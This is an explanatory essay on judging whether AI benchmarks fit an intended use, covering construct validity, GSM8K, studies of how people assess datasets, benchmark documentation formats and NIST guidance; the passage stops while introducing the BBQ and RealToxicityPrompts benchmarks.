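# Can dataset documentation and provenance checks show that an AI benchmark suits its purpose?

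## What must be shown before a benchmark suits its purpose

An AI benchmark is a set of test items together with the metric and scoring procedure that turn a model's answers into a score. The items may be exam questions, photographs to label or programming tasks. The metric is the measure used, such as the percentage of correct answers, and the scoring procedure is everything needed to calculate it, including how a program extracts the final answer from a page of text. Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) define the term similarly in *BenchmarkCards*, as a dataset plus its metrics and the pre-processing and post-processing steps.

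AI benchmarking took its modern form in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, researchers built their systems on public data, and the agency scored the systems on data they had not seen. Scientists now use benchmark scores to justify claims that the benchmarks' designers never had in mind. We therefore need to name a benchmark's intended use, which is the claim or decision that someone wants a score to support, for a stated kind of model and setting.

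### From phenomenon to claim

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers composed the problems, about 1,000 of which form the test set (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total, 72.

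*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, breaks GSM8K into a chain of phenomenon, task, metric and claim. The phenomenon is the ability or property that the benchmark's makers want to measure, in this case multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short word problems. The metric is exact match, so an answer counts as correct only if it equals the reference answer. The claim might be that a model is good at multi-step mathematical reasoning.

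An evaluator observes only the score. Everything else in the chain is inference, and there are several places where it can go wrong.

The exact-match metric checks only the final number and ignores the working. Cobbe and colleagues labelled model-written solutions by final answer to train a second model to judge them, and they note that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. Scoring the test by final answer has the same weakness. When they trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the answer directly, with no intermediate steps, its success rate fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. The written steps therefore helped that model, which is some evidence that the working matters, but the result doesn't show whether the steps were sound.

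A word problem requires reading and calculation as well as reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because arithmetic slips were a common source of error. Bean and colleagues would rather have the benchmark handle arithmetic by letting a model answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. Otherwise, two laboratories can get different scores merely because one supplied a calculator.

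The wording of the claim also matters. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K "generally valid" for measuring performance on grade-school math questions, but they ask for more clarity when readers extend the result to logical reasoning. Keller, Steed and Bergman, who work on AI measurement at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), raise the same concern in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They observe that people often claim a system is capable of mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering math problems.

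### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what people take it to measure. The term comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955 for tests of attributes that nobody can measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales, because a benchmark measures an abstract ability indirectly and there is no definite metric for that ability to check the benchmark against.

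Several kinds of evidence bear on it:

- **Content validity** is the extent to which the items cover all the important parts of the phenomenon. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) has the example of a benchmark for "agentic tool use" that samples only what a program can easily score, such as the success rate of calls to other software.
- **Predictive validity** is the extent to which scores forecast later performance outside the test.
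- **Convergent validity** is the extent to which scores agree with those from other tests of the same or a closely related phenomenon.
- **Discriminant validity** is the extent to which scores fail to track tests of unrelated phenomena.

Discriminant evidence is probably hard to find for language models, because larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most things at once. Even so, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant tests to 56 benchmarks. One of its methods fits a single underlying trait to two benchmarks with the same label, then tests whether that trait improves predictions of models' results on individual items.

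In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Messick describes two broad ways a test can fail. The test may be too narrow and leave out part of what it should cover. It may also let something irrelevant affect the score. For example, weak readers may score too low on a test of subject knowledge, and people who already know the passage may score too high on a reading test.

Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. A model trained on GSM8K's problem about Natalia's clips may produce the answer, 72, without working anything out. Bean and colleagues cite a marked drop in performance on newly written problems similar to GSM8K's, and think contamination is the likely cause. A widely copied test set is more likely to have ended up in the training data of the models it is supposed to test, whereas wide circulation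 is harmless for a dataset used to train a model or study a population, and may even be a reason to choose it.

### Valid for a use

Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and "is not a property of the test", though people speak of a "valid benchmark". Scores depend on the items, who takes the test, and the setting.

A benchmark can stop being useful for its original purpose even if its items stay the same, as GSM8K shows. Cobbe and colleagues built it to diagnose the failures of 2021's models and to compare ways of training them, and it did both well. They found that adding a second model to check solutions helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger. Scores also had plenty of room to rise. They roughly extrapolated that a model given ordinary training on the problems would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to get 80 percent right. The leading models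 now solve nearly all of the problems, so their scores barely distinguish them.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, adds that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, and that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use of the score. Suppose a company wants a model to tutor eleven-year-olds in arithmetic. A high GSM8K score may be good evidence that the model can solve arithmetic word problems, but tutoring also requires the model to notice where a child went wrong, which GSM8K does not test.

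Not everyone uses "validity" to cover both matters. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, treats what a score means and whether a use of it is justified as separate concerns that call for different methods. Other theorists locate validity in the instrument itself, for example in a causal link between the ability and the measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka think this view is compatible with Kane's, because it concerns what validity is, while Kane's concerns how to argue for it. For someone choosing a benchmark, the dispute seems to change the vocabulary more than the work. Whichever account is right, the tutoring company has to find out what the score means and whether a model with that score can teach.

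Freiesleben and Zezulka put the argument into a formula:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here *M(F)* stands for the measured scores of a set of models *F*, *I* for the inference someone wants to draw, and *A* for the assumptions that get them from one to the other. The most modest inference is that a model would do about as well on fresh items of the same kind. For a model *f* and *n* test items, with *x<sub>i</sub>* as the question and *y<sub>i</sub>* as the reference answer, the error on the test is

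$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

With exact match, ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the sum divided by *n* is the share of wrong answers. We want to know the expected error, *R(f)* = E[ℓ(*f(X)*, *Y*)], which is the average loss over the population the test items came from.

The test error is a fair estimate of the expected error if the test items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single population, and are numerous enough. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. Contamination breaks the independence from the model. The size of the test set is the easiest condition to deal with. On 1,000 items, a score of 80 percent has a sampling margin of roughly 2.5 points either way at 95 percent confidence. The population condition is less clear. Nobody drew GSM8K's problems from a list of all grade-school math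 problems, so the population is something like the problems its writers would have gone on to write.

Even if all this holds, the conclusion covers only problems like those in GSM8K. A claim about "mathematical reasoning" also assumes that results carry over to other kinds of math problems, and that solving such problems is what the phrase means. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend defining the inference, writing down the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. A benchmark that does not meet every condition may therefore still support a narrower claim.

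### Recorded, true, sufficient

Verifying a benchmark from its documentation can mean confirming that the information is recorded, that the record is true, or that the record, if true, is enough to support the intended use. These three checks take very different amounts of work.

Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of GSM8K's problems contain breaking errors, based on how often their workers agreed on the answers. A documentation check can confirm that this estimate was reported, but someone has to rework a good number of the problems and count the bad ones to confirm that it is accurate. Even if the true rate is 2 percent, whether that is low enough depends on how the benchmark is used. About 20 broken problems in a test of 1,000 would hardly matter when comparing models that score 50 and 70 percent, but they could account for the entire gap between models that score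 97 and 99 percent.

The best-known format for such records is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, based on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A dataset's creators answer a series of questions by hand about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what they recommend it for. GSM8K's creators did not supply a datasheet, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, although a partial one exists on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Much of what a datasheet would contain is in the original GSM8K paper, so a dataset without a datasheet may still be well documented.

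Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition" or as a demonstration of construct validity, although they allow that a datasheet may contain enough information to reveal that construct validity is lacking. They also do not intend datasheets to track provenance, the record of where data came from, who made or changed it, and how it reached its present form. By their account, a complete datasheet confirms that information is recorded, but other checks must establish whether that information is true and sufficient.

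A record can show that a benchmark is unsuitable for a use far more easily than it can show that it is suitable, because suitability depends on several conditions and a single failure is enough to rule the benchmark out. Suppose a company wants a model to help undergraduates with calculus. The GSM8K paper states that the problems require nothing beyond early algebra. If that is true, the company can reject GSM8K on that basis alone. The model may still be excellent at calculus, but GSM8K can't show it. A company that wants a model to tutor eleven-year-olds will find the same statement encouraging, but it still won't know whether the model saw the items in training, whether the reference answers are right, or whether a child could follow the model's working.

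Public documentation is often too sparse even to show that a benchmark is unsuitable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes benchmark documentation that doesn't define the phenomenon being measured and gives little item-level evidence for the intended interpretation of the scores. Keller and colleagues still list as an open question how evaluators can assess an existing benchmark's validity from public information.

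People who search for ordinary datasets already have habits for judging whether one is suitable, and those habits are a reasonable place to start. For a benchmark, the first check is to state the intended use, because documentation can only be judged adequate for a particular use. NIST's draft guide, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also begins with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. The evaluator then reads the documentation against the stated use, with some idea of how far to trust such documents. After that, the evaluator traces where the items came from, inspects the items and their scoring, and looks for signs that the model has already seen them. The last check is to compare scores with performance in the intended setting. It is usually the most expensive check, and the only one in which the evaluator observes the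 model doing the intended job.

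## How people judge whether a dataset fits their purpose

Most research on how people judge datasets has looked at people searching for structured data, meaning spreadsheets, tables and databases that somebody else made. *The Trials and Tribulations of Working with Structured Data* (2017) presents a framework that several later studies build on. The framework comes from interviews with 20 people who used data in their jobs, among them a crime analyst, a quantitative trader and an artist. Koesten (2019) gives a full account of the interviews in *A User Centred Perspective on Structured Data Discovery*.

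### Relevance, usability and quality

Koesten asked the interviewees what they did with data, how they looked for it, and what they needed to know before choosing it. She grouped their answers to the last question under relevance, usability and quality.

To judge relevance, or whether the data bears on the task, interviewees wanted a summary of the data, its context, what it covered, the period it came from, and why somebody had collected it. They also cared about granularity, or level of detail. Data on the right subject can be unsuitable simply because it isn't detailed enough. For example, an area's average deprivation figure can hide pockets of deprivation, just as a benchmark's overall score can hide a model's weaknesses.

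Usability is about whether a person can work with the data. It includes the licence, access, file format, language and schema (how the data is organised), as well as whether a machine can read the file and whether the user may share the data. It also includes labels and explanations of the variables. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees had struggled with inconsistent labels or missing documentation, and one of them, a data scientist, said that hunting for documentation was the hardest part.

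Under quality, Koesten lists collection methods, provenance, completeness, consistent formatting and labelling, and what the creators left out. Eleven interviewees wanted to know more about collection methods so they could judge how those choices would affect their own analysis. One gave the example of snake bites, which people are much more likely to record in urban areas. A map of recorded bites therefore partly reflects where people keep records, and nobody could discover that by looking at the spreadsheet. Provenance counts as a sign of quality because it gives readers a reason to trust or doubt numbers they can't check directly.

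A data manager in public administration described working with good-quality data that was "not really designed for my purpose". He used it anyway because it was the best he had, and told the decision-makers about the uncertainty. Most of the interviewees were comfortable with that sort of compromise as long as someone had made the limitations clear.

Their priorities also depended on the task. People who were building something with the data, such as a tool or a statistical model, gave high priority to provenance, collection methods, licences and updates. People who wanted to answer a question paid more attention to coverage and granularity. Someone choosing a benchmark usually wants to answer a question about a model. If the same pattern holds for benchmarks, they may focus on the topics covered and pay too little attention to where the items came from.

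In a survey of research on dataset search, Chapman, Simperl and colleagues (2019) describe two datasets that suit different purposes. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the American Automobile Association phoned every petrol station in the New York City area twice to find out which had fuel. The resulting dataset was complete, clean and easy to use, but out of date by the time it was released. A collection of tweets about the same shortage was incomplete and full of messy place names, but it stayed current throughout the clean-up. The phone survey would suit someone who needs tidy data and doesn't much care about timing, while someone reconstructing when fuel was available would have good reason to pick the tweets. Chapman and colleagues add that published metadata, such as a dataset's title, description and publisher, may lack the information a user needs to make this choice.

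### What people look for, and what they pass on

Interviews with 20 people can't show how common each concern is. *Everything you always wanted to know about a dataset* (Koesten, Simperl and colleagues, 2018) comes closer, using diaries kept by 69 university students, most of them taking a master's degree in data science. The students had two weeks to find two to five datasets for a project of their choice. After each search, they answered questions about what they needed to know, what made a dataset relevant, and how they judged its quality. The researchers sorted the answers in 269 diaries under the three headings from the earlier interviews.

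File format came up most often, in 44 percent of the diaries, followed by scope, such as the places and dates covered (36 percent), provenance (28 percent) and granularity (19 percent). Students mentioned provenance, which for them included the publisher's authority and the original context, more often than accuracy, completeness, timeliness or cleanliness. This may be partly because a student can see who published a dataset in a few seconds, whereas checking its accuracy takes a second source or a lot of work.

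In only 14 percent of the diaries, students observed that relevance is relative and that they had to look at several datasets together to judge any one of them. The assignment encouraged this by requiring at least two datasets and leaving the topic open. Comparing datasets is still sensible, because one with yearly figures may seem adequate until you find one with monthly figures.

The open topic probably also explains why only about 6 percent of the diaries mentioned access, because students who couldn't get some data could change their project. An evaluator who has to support a particular claim about a model can't change the project, except by narrowing the claim.

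The same researchers then studied what people tell others about a dataset. In a lab, 30 people with some training or work experience in data each described five unfamiliar spreadsheets for a reader who couldn't see them, using up to 100 words per spreadsheet. Another 50 people were paid to do a similar task online. After removing spam, the researchers had 360 summaries of 25 datasets.

Nearly all the writers gave the topic in a phrase, and most then mentioned the column headers. The lab group was more critical than the online group. For the same five datasets, 45 percent of the lab summaries mentioned provenance and 55 percent commented on quality, compared with 24 percent and 23 percent of the online summaries. Koesten and colleagues attribute this difference to the lab group's greater experience with data.

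Whether a writer mentioned provenance depended heavily on the file. In the lab, 90 percent of the summaries of a swine flu spreadsheet mentioned it, because the spreadsheet had a column of links to its sources. For a list of people killed by US police, only 10 percent did. The summaries covered collection methods even less well. Students had recorded sample sizes, control groups and possible bias in their diaries, but people describing an unfamiliar file could only raise questions about these. One writer assumed that a column of earthquake magnitudes used the Richter scale, because the file didn't name one.

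Koesten and colleagues also compared these concerns with schema.org and DCAT, two standard vocabularies for describing datasets on the web. At the time, neither had a field for statements about quality, although both had several for provenance. A publisher could therefore fill in every field without recording a known defect.

### Reading an unfamiliar spreadsheet

Sensemaking is the process by which a person works out what a dataset contains and means. Koesten, Gregory and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Talking datasets* by interviewing 31 researchers from fields ranging from palaeontology to musicology. Each researcher brought data they already knew, which 27 of them had created themselves, and described it aloud. They then described a spreadsheet they had never seen, which listed swine flu cases and deaths by country. The interviewers chose it partly for its faults, including missing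 values, inconsistent formatting and ambiguous columns. They also recorded the screens of 26 participants.

Koesten and colleagues group what people did into inspecting, engaging and placing. Inspecting means getting an overview. Of the recorded participants, nine began by scrolling down, eight by clicking on the column headers and seven by scrolling to the far right. The topic was one of the first two things that 24 of the 31 participants mentioned, and about half mentioned the format or size equally early. Hardly anyone sorted, filtered or calculated anything, though the interviews left little time for it.

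Engaging means working with a dataset's contents by comparing columns, looking at particular values and asking what the blanks stand for. Oddities often prompted people to do this. One column of the swine flu spreadsheet has 626 confirmed deaths for Argentina, while another, headed "swineflu deaths", has "no" for the same country. A participant who noticed this kind of mismatch concluded that either the formula was wrong or he had completely misunderstood the column. Another was startled by the Falkland Islands' very high death rate per million, then realised it came from a single death in a tiny population.

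Abbreviations also confused some participants. One wondered whether the column headed "Long", which holds longitudes, was related to longevity. The participant ruled that out because the column contained negative numbers, then gave up on it. Another guessed that "Long" and "Lat" were geographical but had never come across the abbreviations.

The first participant was lucky that the column included negative numbers, because Afghanistan's entry of 65 would pass for a life expectancy. Understanding the header isn't enough either, because in the rows that Koesten and colleagues reproduce, the two coordinates are swapped for Australia, Austria and Argentina. A reader who trusted the headers would put Australia at an impossible latitude of 133 degrees. To catch the swap, someone has to know what the column means and check the values against something outside the file.

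Placing means relating the data to the study that produced it, to the norms of a field, and to the world. Participants disagreed most about the swine flu figures when placing them. One thought the list included essentially every country, another asked whether it had all of them or only a quarter, and a third asked whether the deaths were a full count or an estimate from a sample. Participants kept asking why somebody had made the dataset, and without an answer they struggled to say what it represented.

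Placing a benchmark means asking what its items are a sample of. A reader can inspect and engage with GSM8K by opening its file, but the file alone isn't enough to decide whether its math problems represent "mathematical reasoning".

### What creators leave out

The participants in *Talking datasets* found their own data much easier to describe than other people's. But their descriptions show that much of the knowledge they relied on was tacit, meaning they had not written it down.

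Some of the knowledge needed to understand the data was vocabulary. A participant who worked with liver data called AFP (alpha-fetoprotein, a marker used in deciding on transplants) a classic abbreviation that everybody knows. That is probably true within liver surgery, but people outside the field may not recognize it. Users also needed to know about choices made while preparing the data. A social care researcher had merged several sets of age bands into one very broad range because the original records grouped people differently. Anyone who later used the merged column without knowing this might think the study had never collected finer detail.

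Creators also know that they forget things. One participant's team tried hard to document how they had coded and changed their data, but the participant was still sure that they had missed something. Another had to go back and ask a colleague what column D meant before the colleague's file made sense. In several interviews, an important detail came out only when the researcher and the interviewer looked at the data together. For example, the interviewer learned this way that the timing of one set of coral reef images mattered.

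Many participants said they would give a close colleague more detail about the conditions, assumptions and errors than they would give an outsider, because a colleague would know what to do with it. But they would not explain common abbreviations or the basics of the field, so documentation written for insiders can be detailed and still confuse other readers.

Structured forms such as datasheets and data cards can prompt creators to record more, but only about things the form covers or the creators realise they know. Benchmarks also involve unwritten details, such as a laboratory's habit of letting its models use a calculator.

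### Search tools that help with the judging

Some newer tools do part of this assessment for the searcher, and an early attempt used ordinary chatbots. Walker, Koutsiana and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Datasets*, held three workshops in which people asked ChatGPT or Google's Bard to find them data. The chatbots sometimes made datasets up, and twenty of the participants asked for a link or a source. In one exchange, ChatGPT first said that no dataset existed on a certain kind of hate speech. When the participant named one, ChatGPT replied that experts had annotated it but gave no source. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but an unsourced answer about a dataset's provenance still can't replace a documented record.

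*Rethinking Dataset Discovery with DataScout* (Lin, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool designed to help people judge whether a dataset fits their task. The user describes a task, and for each dataset a language model writes a short note on how the data would help with that task and where it falls short. DataScout also suggests better search terms and lets users filter by the meaning of a column, so a search for "movie name" also finds columns headed "title".

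Twelve people with data science experience each ran their own search on three tools: DataScout, a stripped-down version without the notes and suggestions, and Kaggle, a popular website for sharing datasets. With DataScout, they took an average of 37 seconds to assess whether a dataset was suitable, compared with 115 seconds on the stripped-down version and 134 on Kaggle. Ten of the 12 found a dataset with DataScout, compared with six and seven on the other two tools.

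Those results are stronger evidence about speed than about accuracy, because a search counted as successful if the participant thought at least one dataset was promising enough to investigate further, and there was no set of correct answers. Participants' ratings of the results' relevance did not differ significantly between the three tools. Lin and colleagues also found that showing the notes straight away sometimes interfered with people's own judgement, and two participants said they would rather see the raw data.

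The notes could be useful. One participant wanted to predict basketball results from LaMelo Ball's three-point shots and was looking at a dataset covering 2008 to 2014. After reading in the note that Ball's NBA career began in 2020, the participant dropped the dataset and paid more attention to dates from then on, even on Kaggle. This conflict was relatively easy to catch because anyone could look up both facts. The swapped coordinates in the swine flu spreadsheet would be harder to catch, and so would an age band that somebody had merged without saying so.

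### Were they right?

These studies record how people judge datasets, but seldom whether their judgments are correct. In the interviews and diaries, people said what mattered to them. The students answered the diary questions as part of their coursework and were asked directly how they could tell that data was good, so some may have written what they thought a careful person would write. *Talking datasets* examined how people made sense of a spreadsheet and did not mark their descriptions right or wrong.

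A later experiment in Koesten's thesis is a partial exception. She showed people search results in different layouts and counted the true and false positives among the datasets they picked. That measures whether people can pick out the relevant datasets from a list. To find out whether they chose well, researchers would need to follow them until they had used the data, and ideally try the datasets they had rejected as well.

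So relevance, usability and quality are best treated as a list of what people look at. The list is a reasonable checklist, since experienced people in very different jobs raised much the same concerns. Students mentioned file format more often than accuracy, but that doesn't make file format a better guide to whether a dataset suits its purpose.

### What carries over to benchmarks

One person in these studies was looking for benchmarks, specifically for code written by language models. Lin and colleagues watched this participant and seven other people search for data before building DataScout. After going through the top results, the participant realised that most of the datasets didn't include the prompt, the instruction given to the model, which is needed to rerun the test properly. The participant hadn't thought to ask for the prompt until seeing several datasets that lacked it.

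A missing prompt is an ordinary documentation problem, and most dataset criteria have an equally direct counterpart for benchmarks. Three properties of a benchmark have no counterpart in datasets because they depend on a model as well as the data.

Someone choosing a benchmark has to ask whether its scoring program will mark correct answers wrong. This question doesn't arise for a spreadsheet of swine flu deaths, which has no scoring procedure. They also need to know whether the scores distinguish the models they want to compare, which GSM8K's scores barely do for today's leading models. Finally, contamination may have already exposed the models to the test questions. The benchmark's creators can't rule this out in a document written at release, because they don't know what later models will train on.

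| Heading | Criterion for a dataset | Counterpart for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Original purpose and context | The phenomenon the makers wanted to measure, and the models they had in mind |
| Relevance | Coverage | The parts of the phenomenon that the items sample |
| Relevance | Granularity | Results for each item or topic, as well as an overall score |
| Relevance | Time frame | The dates of the items and of their source material |
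| Relevance | Summary | A short account of the task, the metric and the intended use |
| Usability | Labels, schema and documentation of variables | The meaning of each field, including the prompt and the reference answer |
| Usability | Language | The language of the items and of the expected answers |
| Usability | Format and machine readability | Items and scoring code that the evaluator can run |
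| Usability | Access, licence and ability to share | Permission to obtain the items, test a model on them and publish the results |
| Quality | Collection methods | How people wrote, selected and checked the items |
| Quality | Provenance | The sources of the items, and any changes between versions |
| Quality | Completeness and exclusions | Missing items, and items that the makers removed, with their reasons |
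| Quality | Consistent formatting and labelling | Consistent instructions and answer formats across items |
| Quality | Accuracy | Correct reference answers |
| Benchmarks only | None | Scoring: whether the procedure gives each answer the mark it deserves |
| Benchmarks only | None | Separation: whether scores distinguish the models under comparison |
| Benchmarks only | None | Prior exposure: whether a model has already seen the items or their answers |

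## Stating the intended use and reading the documentation against it

The intended use needs to be specific enough that a fact in a benchmark's documentation could contradict it. It needs to specify the model, the phenomenon, the population of tasks, the setting and the decision. If a company building a chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms says only that it wants a model that is "good at medicine", almost any medical benchmark will seem suitable, because nothing in the documentation could conflict with that aim.

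| Part | Too vague | Specific enough to contradict | A documented fact that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Our chatbot | One named version, with the company's instructions and no web search | The published score is for a model with web search |
| Phenomenon | Medical knowledge | Choosing the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance | The items ask only for a diagnosis |
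| Population of tasks | Health questions | New symptoms in adults, who describe them in English in their own words | Physicians wrote the items |
| Setting | Patients will use it | A patient and the model exchange several messages, and no clinician reads them | Each item is a single prompt with all the facts |
| Decision | See how well it does | Launch only if the model misses fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies | The results give overall accuracy and no count of missed emergencies |

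The decision is worth writing down even when it seems obvious, because it can rule out a benchmark on size alone. Say a benchmark includes 50 emergencies and the model recognises all of them. If the model's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect run is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>, which is still 5 percent when *p* is about 5.8 percent. A perfect score is therefore compatible with nearly six times the company's limit. To bring the upper bound down to 1 percent, the benchmark needs *n* emergencies, with no misses, where

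$$(1 - 0.01)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge 299.$$

This assumes the test emergencies are independent draws from the ones the chatbot will meet. Documentation usually gives the total number of items, so the company may have to count the emergencies itself.

The decision also affects the choice of metric. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of a hiring tool. An employer who is worried about missing good applicants cares about recall, the share of strong applicants that the tool finds. An employer with little time for interviews cares about precision, the share of shortlisted applicants who are strong. If 20 of 100 applicants are strong, a model that shortlists 40 people, including 19 of the strong ones, has a recall of 95 percent and a precision of 48 percent. A model that shortlists 12, including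 11 strong ones, has a recall of 55 percent and a precision of 92 percent. The first employer should choose the first model and the second employer the second, even though both are using the same test results.

### Official guidance on choosing a benchmark

In AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST asks evaluators to define objectives and select benchmarks before running anything, and to qualify their claims when reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST also treats measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments. This practice would suit the patient chatbot, because average accuracy counts a missed heart attack the same as a missed cold.

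The Princeton University researchers want NIST to make reliability a separate objective. An AI agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time might fail on the same tasks in every run or on different ones each time. A company can give the failing tasks to a person only if they stay the same. Average accuracy is identical in both cases, so a claim about consistency needs a benchmark that people can run repeatedly on the same items. The researchers add that 90 percent accuracy may be adequate when a person checks the output and inadequate when nobody does, which is a good reason to include in the intended use how the output will be checked.

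AI 800-2 is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. In early December, the list of updates from the NIST centre responsible for the draft still included no final version, so for now AI 800-2 is a draft rather than a standard.

The International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, based its July 2026 guide partly on that draft. The guide is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. To choose a test, evaluators should survey the public benchmarks and write down what they expect each one to measure. They should then check that expectation against what is known about how the benchmark's makers built and validated it, and read some of the items if they can. They should also consider whether the test is hard enough to distinguish between the candidate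 models.

The Network's instructions include recording how the benchmark relates to the objective. A benchmark may measure the phenomenon directly, measure something conceptually related, or predict an outcome of interest. For the patient chatbot, a test of level-of-care decisions would be a direct measure, and the company would mainly need to check that it covers enough kinds of cases in a realistic format. A medical licensing exam measures something related, so the company would need to argue that exam knowledge leads to good advice. To use any benchmark as a predictor, the company would need evidence that models with higher scores had done better with patients. Documentation often gives the most support for treating a benchmark as a direct measure, because it usually describes the test items in more detail than anything that happened outside the test.

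Stating the intended use precisely may also show that a benchmark is the wrong tool. If the company wants to know whether patients make better decisions with the chatbot than with a search engine, it is asking about uplift, the improvement in what people can do with the AI. The Network's guide excludes uplift studies. In November 2026, NIST opened a separate draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence. If no existing test fits an organisation's use, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for building a custom assessment from the organisation's own objectives.

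### What each format records

Once the intended use is written down, the evaluator can look for anything in the documentation that contradicts it. The number of contradictions they can find depends partly on the documentation's format, because several popular formats were not designed for benchmarks.

A datasheet covers the data's purpose, contents, collection, preprocessing, distribution and maintenance. Creators also list known errors and tasks for which people should not use the data. This information can rule out a benchmark, but a datasheet has no section on how to score a model's answers. Data Cards, which Google researchers proposed in 2022, contain much of the same information for readers with different levels of expertise. The template has room for sample data points and a glossary, which would have helped the people who puzzled over "Long" in the swine flu spreadsheet.

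Croissant, a metadata format that Google helped to develop, builds on the schema.org vocabulary to describe a dataset's files and fields, mainly so that software can find and load them. An optional extension has fields for matters such as collection and labelling. Sokol and colleagues point out that a benchmark also needs information about evaluation methods and metrics, which dataset descriptions of this kind don't supply. For example, a perfect Croissant record for GSM8K would let a program load every question and answer, but it would not specify that only the final number should be compared. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) outlines a future standard for documenting datasets and models, so it may also leave out the evaluation details that benchmarks need.

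Sokol and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards, a format that adds the missing scoring information. The template covers the benchmark's goal and audience, its data, its methods and metrics, the risks it targets, and ethical and legal matters. It has fields for the exact calculation, the meaning of high and low scores, results from earlier models, and uses that would misrepresent the benchmark. It has no field for a sample item, a version number, a release date or contamination, so someone comparing two cards could miss that one benchmark is six years older than the other.

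Eval Factsheets, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2025, describe an evaluation under five headings: context, scope, structure, method and alignment. Alignment here covers evidence that the evaluation is valid, reliable and robust, and doesn't refer to a model's values. This gives creators a set place to argue for construct validity. Their argument may be weak, but readers will know where to find it.

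Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine information about benchmarks with records of individual test runs and details of the models. Their framework has five categories, which follow an evaluation from design to publication. It covers contamination under the steps to take before running a test. They turned only part of the framework into fields, leaving out decisions that are rarely documented publicly, such as pilot runs.

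Their cards also break a benchmark's name into levels. Someone might report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Reuel and colleagues list the levels behind that score: the MATH family, a collection by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced-math portion, and the metric, accuracy. A company that wants help with elementary arithmetic can then see that the score is for advanced math, which it might not realize from "MATH: 0.994" alone.

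The cards carry four automatic signals, which flag missing run settings, show how much of the documentation is filled in, identify whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, and compare scores from different reporters. Reuel and colleagues call the third signal "provenance", but it doesn't show who wrote the test items or where they came from.

For each format, the table gives the heading under which the answer belongs. "Optional" means the answer goes in an extension or a free-text description.

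| Question | Datasheets | Data Cards | Croissant | BenchmarkCards | Eval Factsheets | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the makers intend it for? | Motivation | Motivations | Optional | Goal, audience | Scope | Design |
| Where did the items come from? | Collection | Provenance | Optional | Source | Structure | Design |
| How does the scoring work? | None | Past results only | None | Methods, metrics, calculation | Method | Before execution |
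| What are its known limits? | Composition, uses | Unsuitable uses | Optional | Limitations, out-of-scope uses | Alignment | Design |
| Could a model have seen the items? | None | None | None | None | Alignment, if creators raise it | Before execution |
| Which settings produced a given score? | None | None | None | None | None | Execution |

Creators leave many documentation headings blank. Even a full set of answers would not cover whether the benchmark suits the patient chatbot, because the creators did not know about the chatbot. The evaluator has to compare the documentation with the chatbot's intended use.

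### Choosing between BBQ and RealToxicityPrompts

Sokol and colleagues print the cards for two benchmarks about harmful language side by side, which makes it convenient to test how much a card helps someone judge whether a benchmark suits their purpose.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, has 58,492 items based on handwritten templates. Some are ambiguous. For example, an item might mention an older and a younger job applicant and ask which one struggled with the computer, without giving any clue. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the older applicant is relying on a stereotype. Other items contain the answer, so they test whether a model lets a stereotype override it.

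RealToxicityPrompts has 100,000 sentence-level prompts from web text. The model being tested continues each one, and Perspective API, an automated tool, scores the continuations for toxicity.

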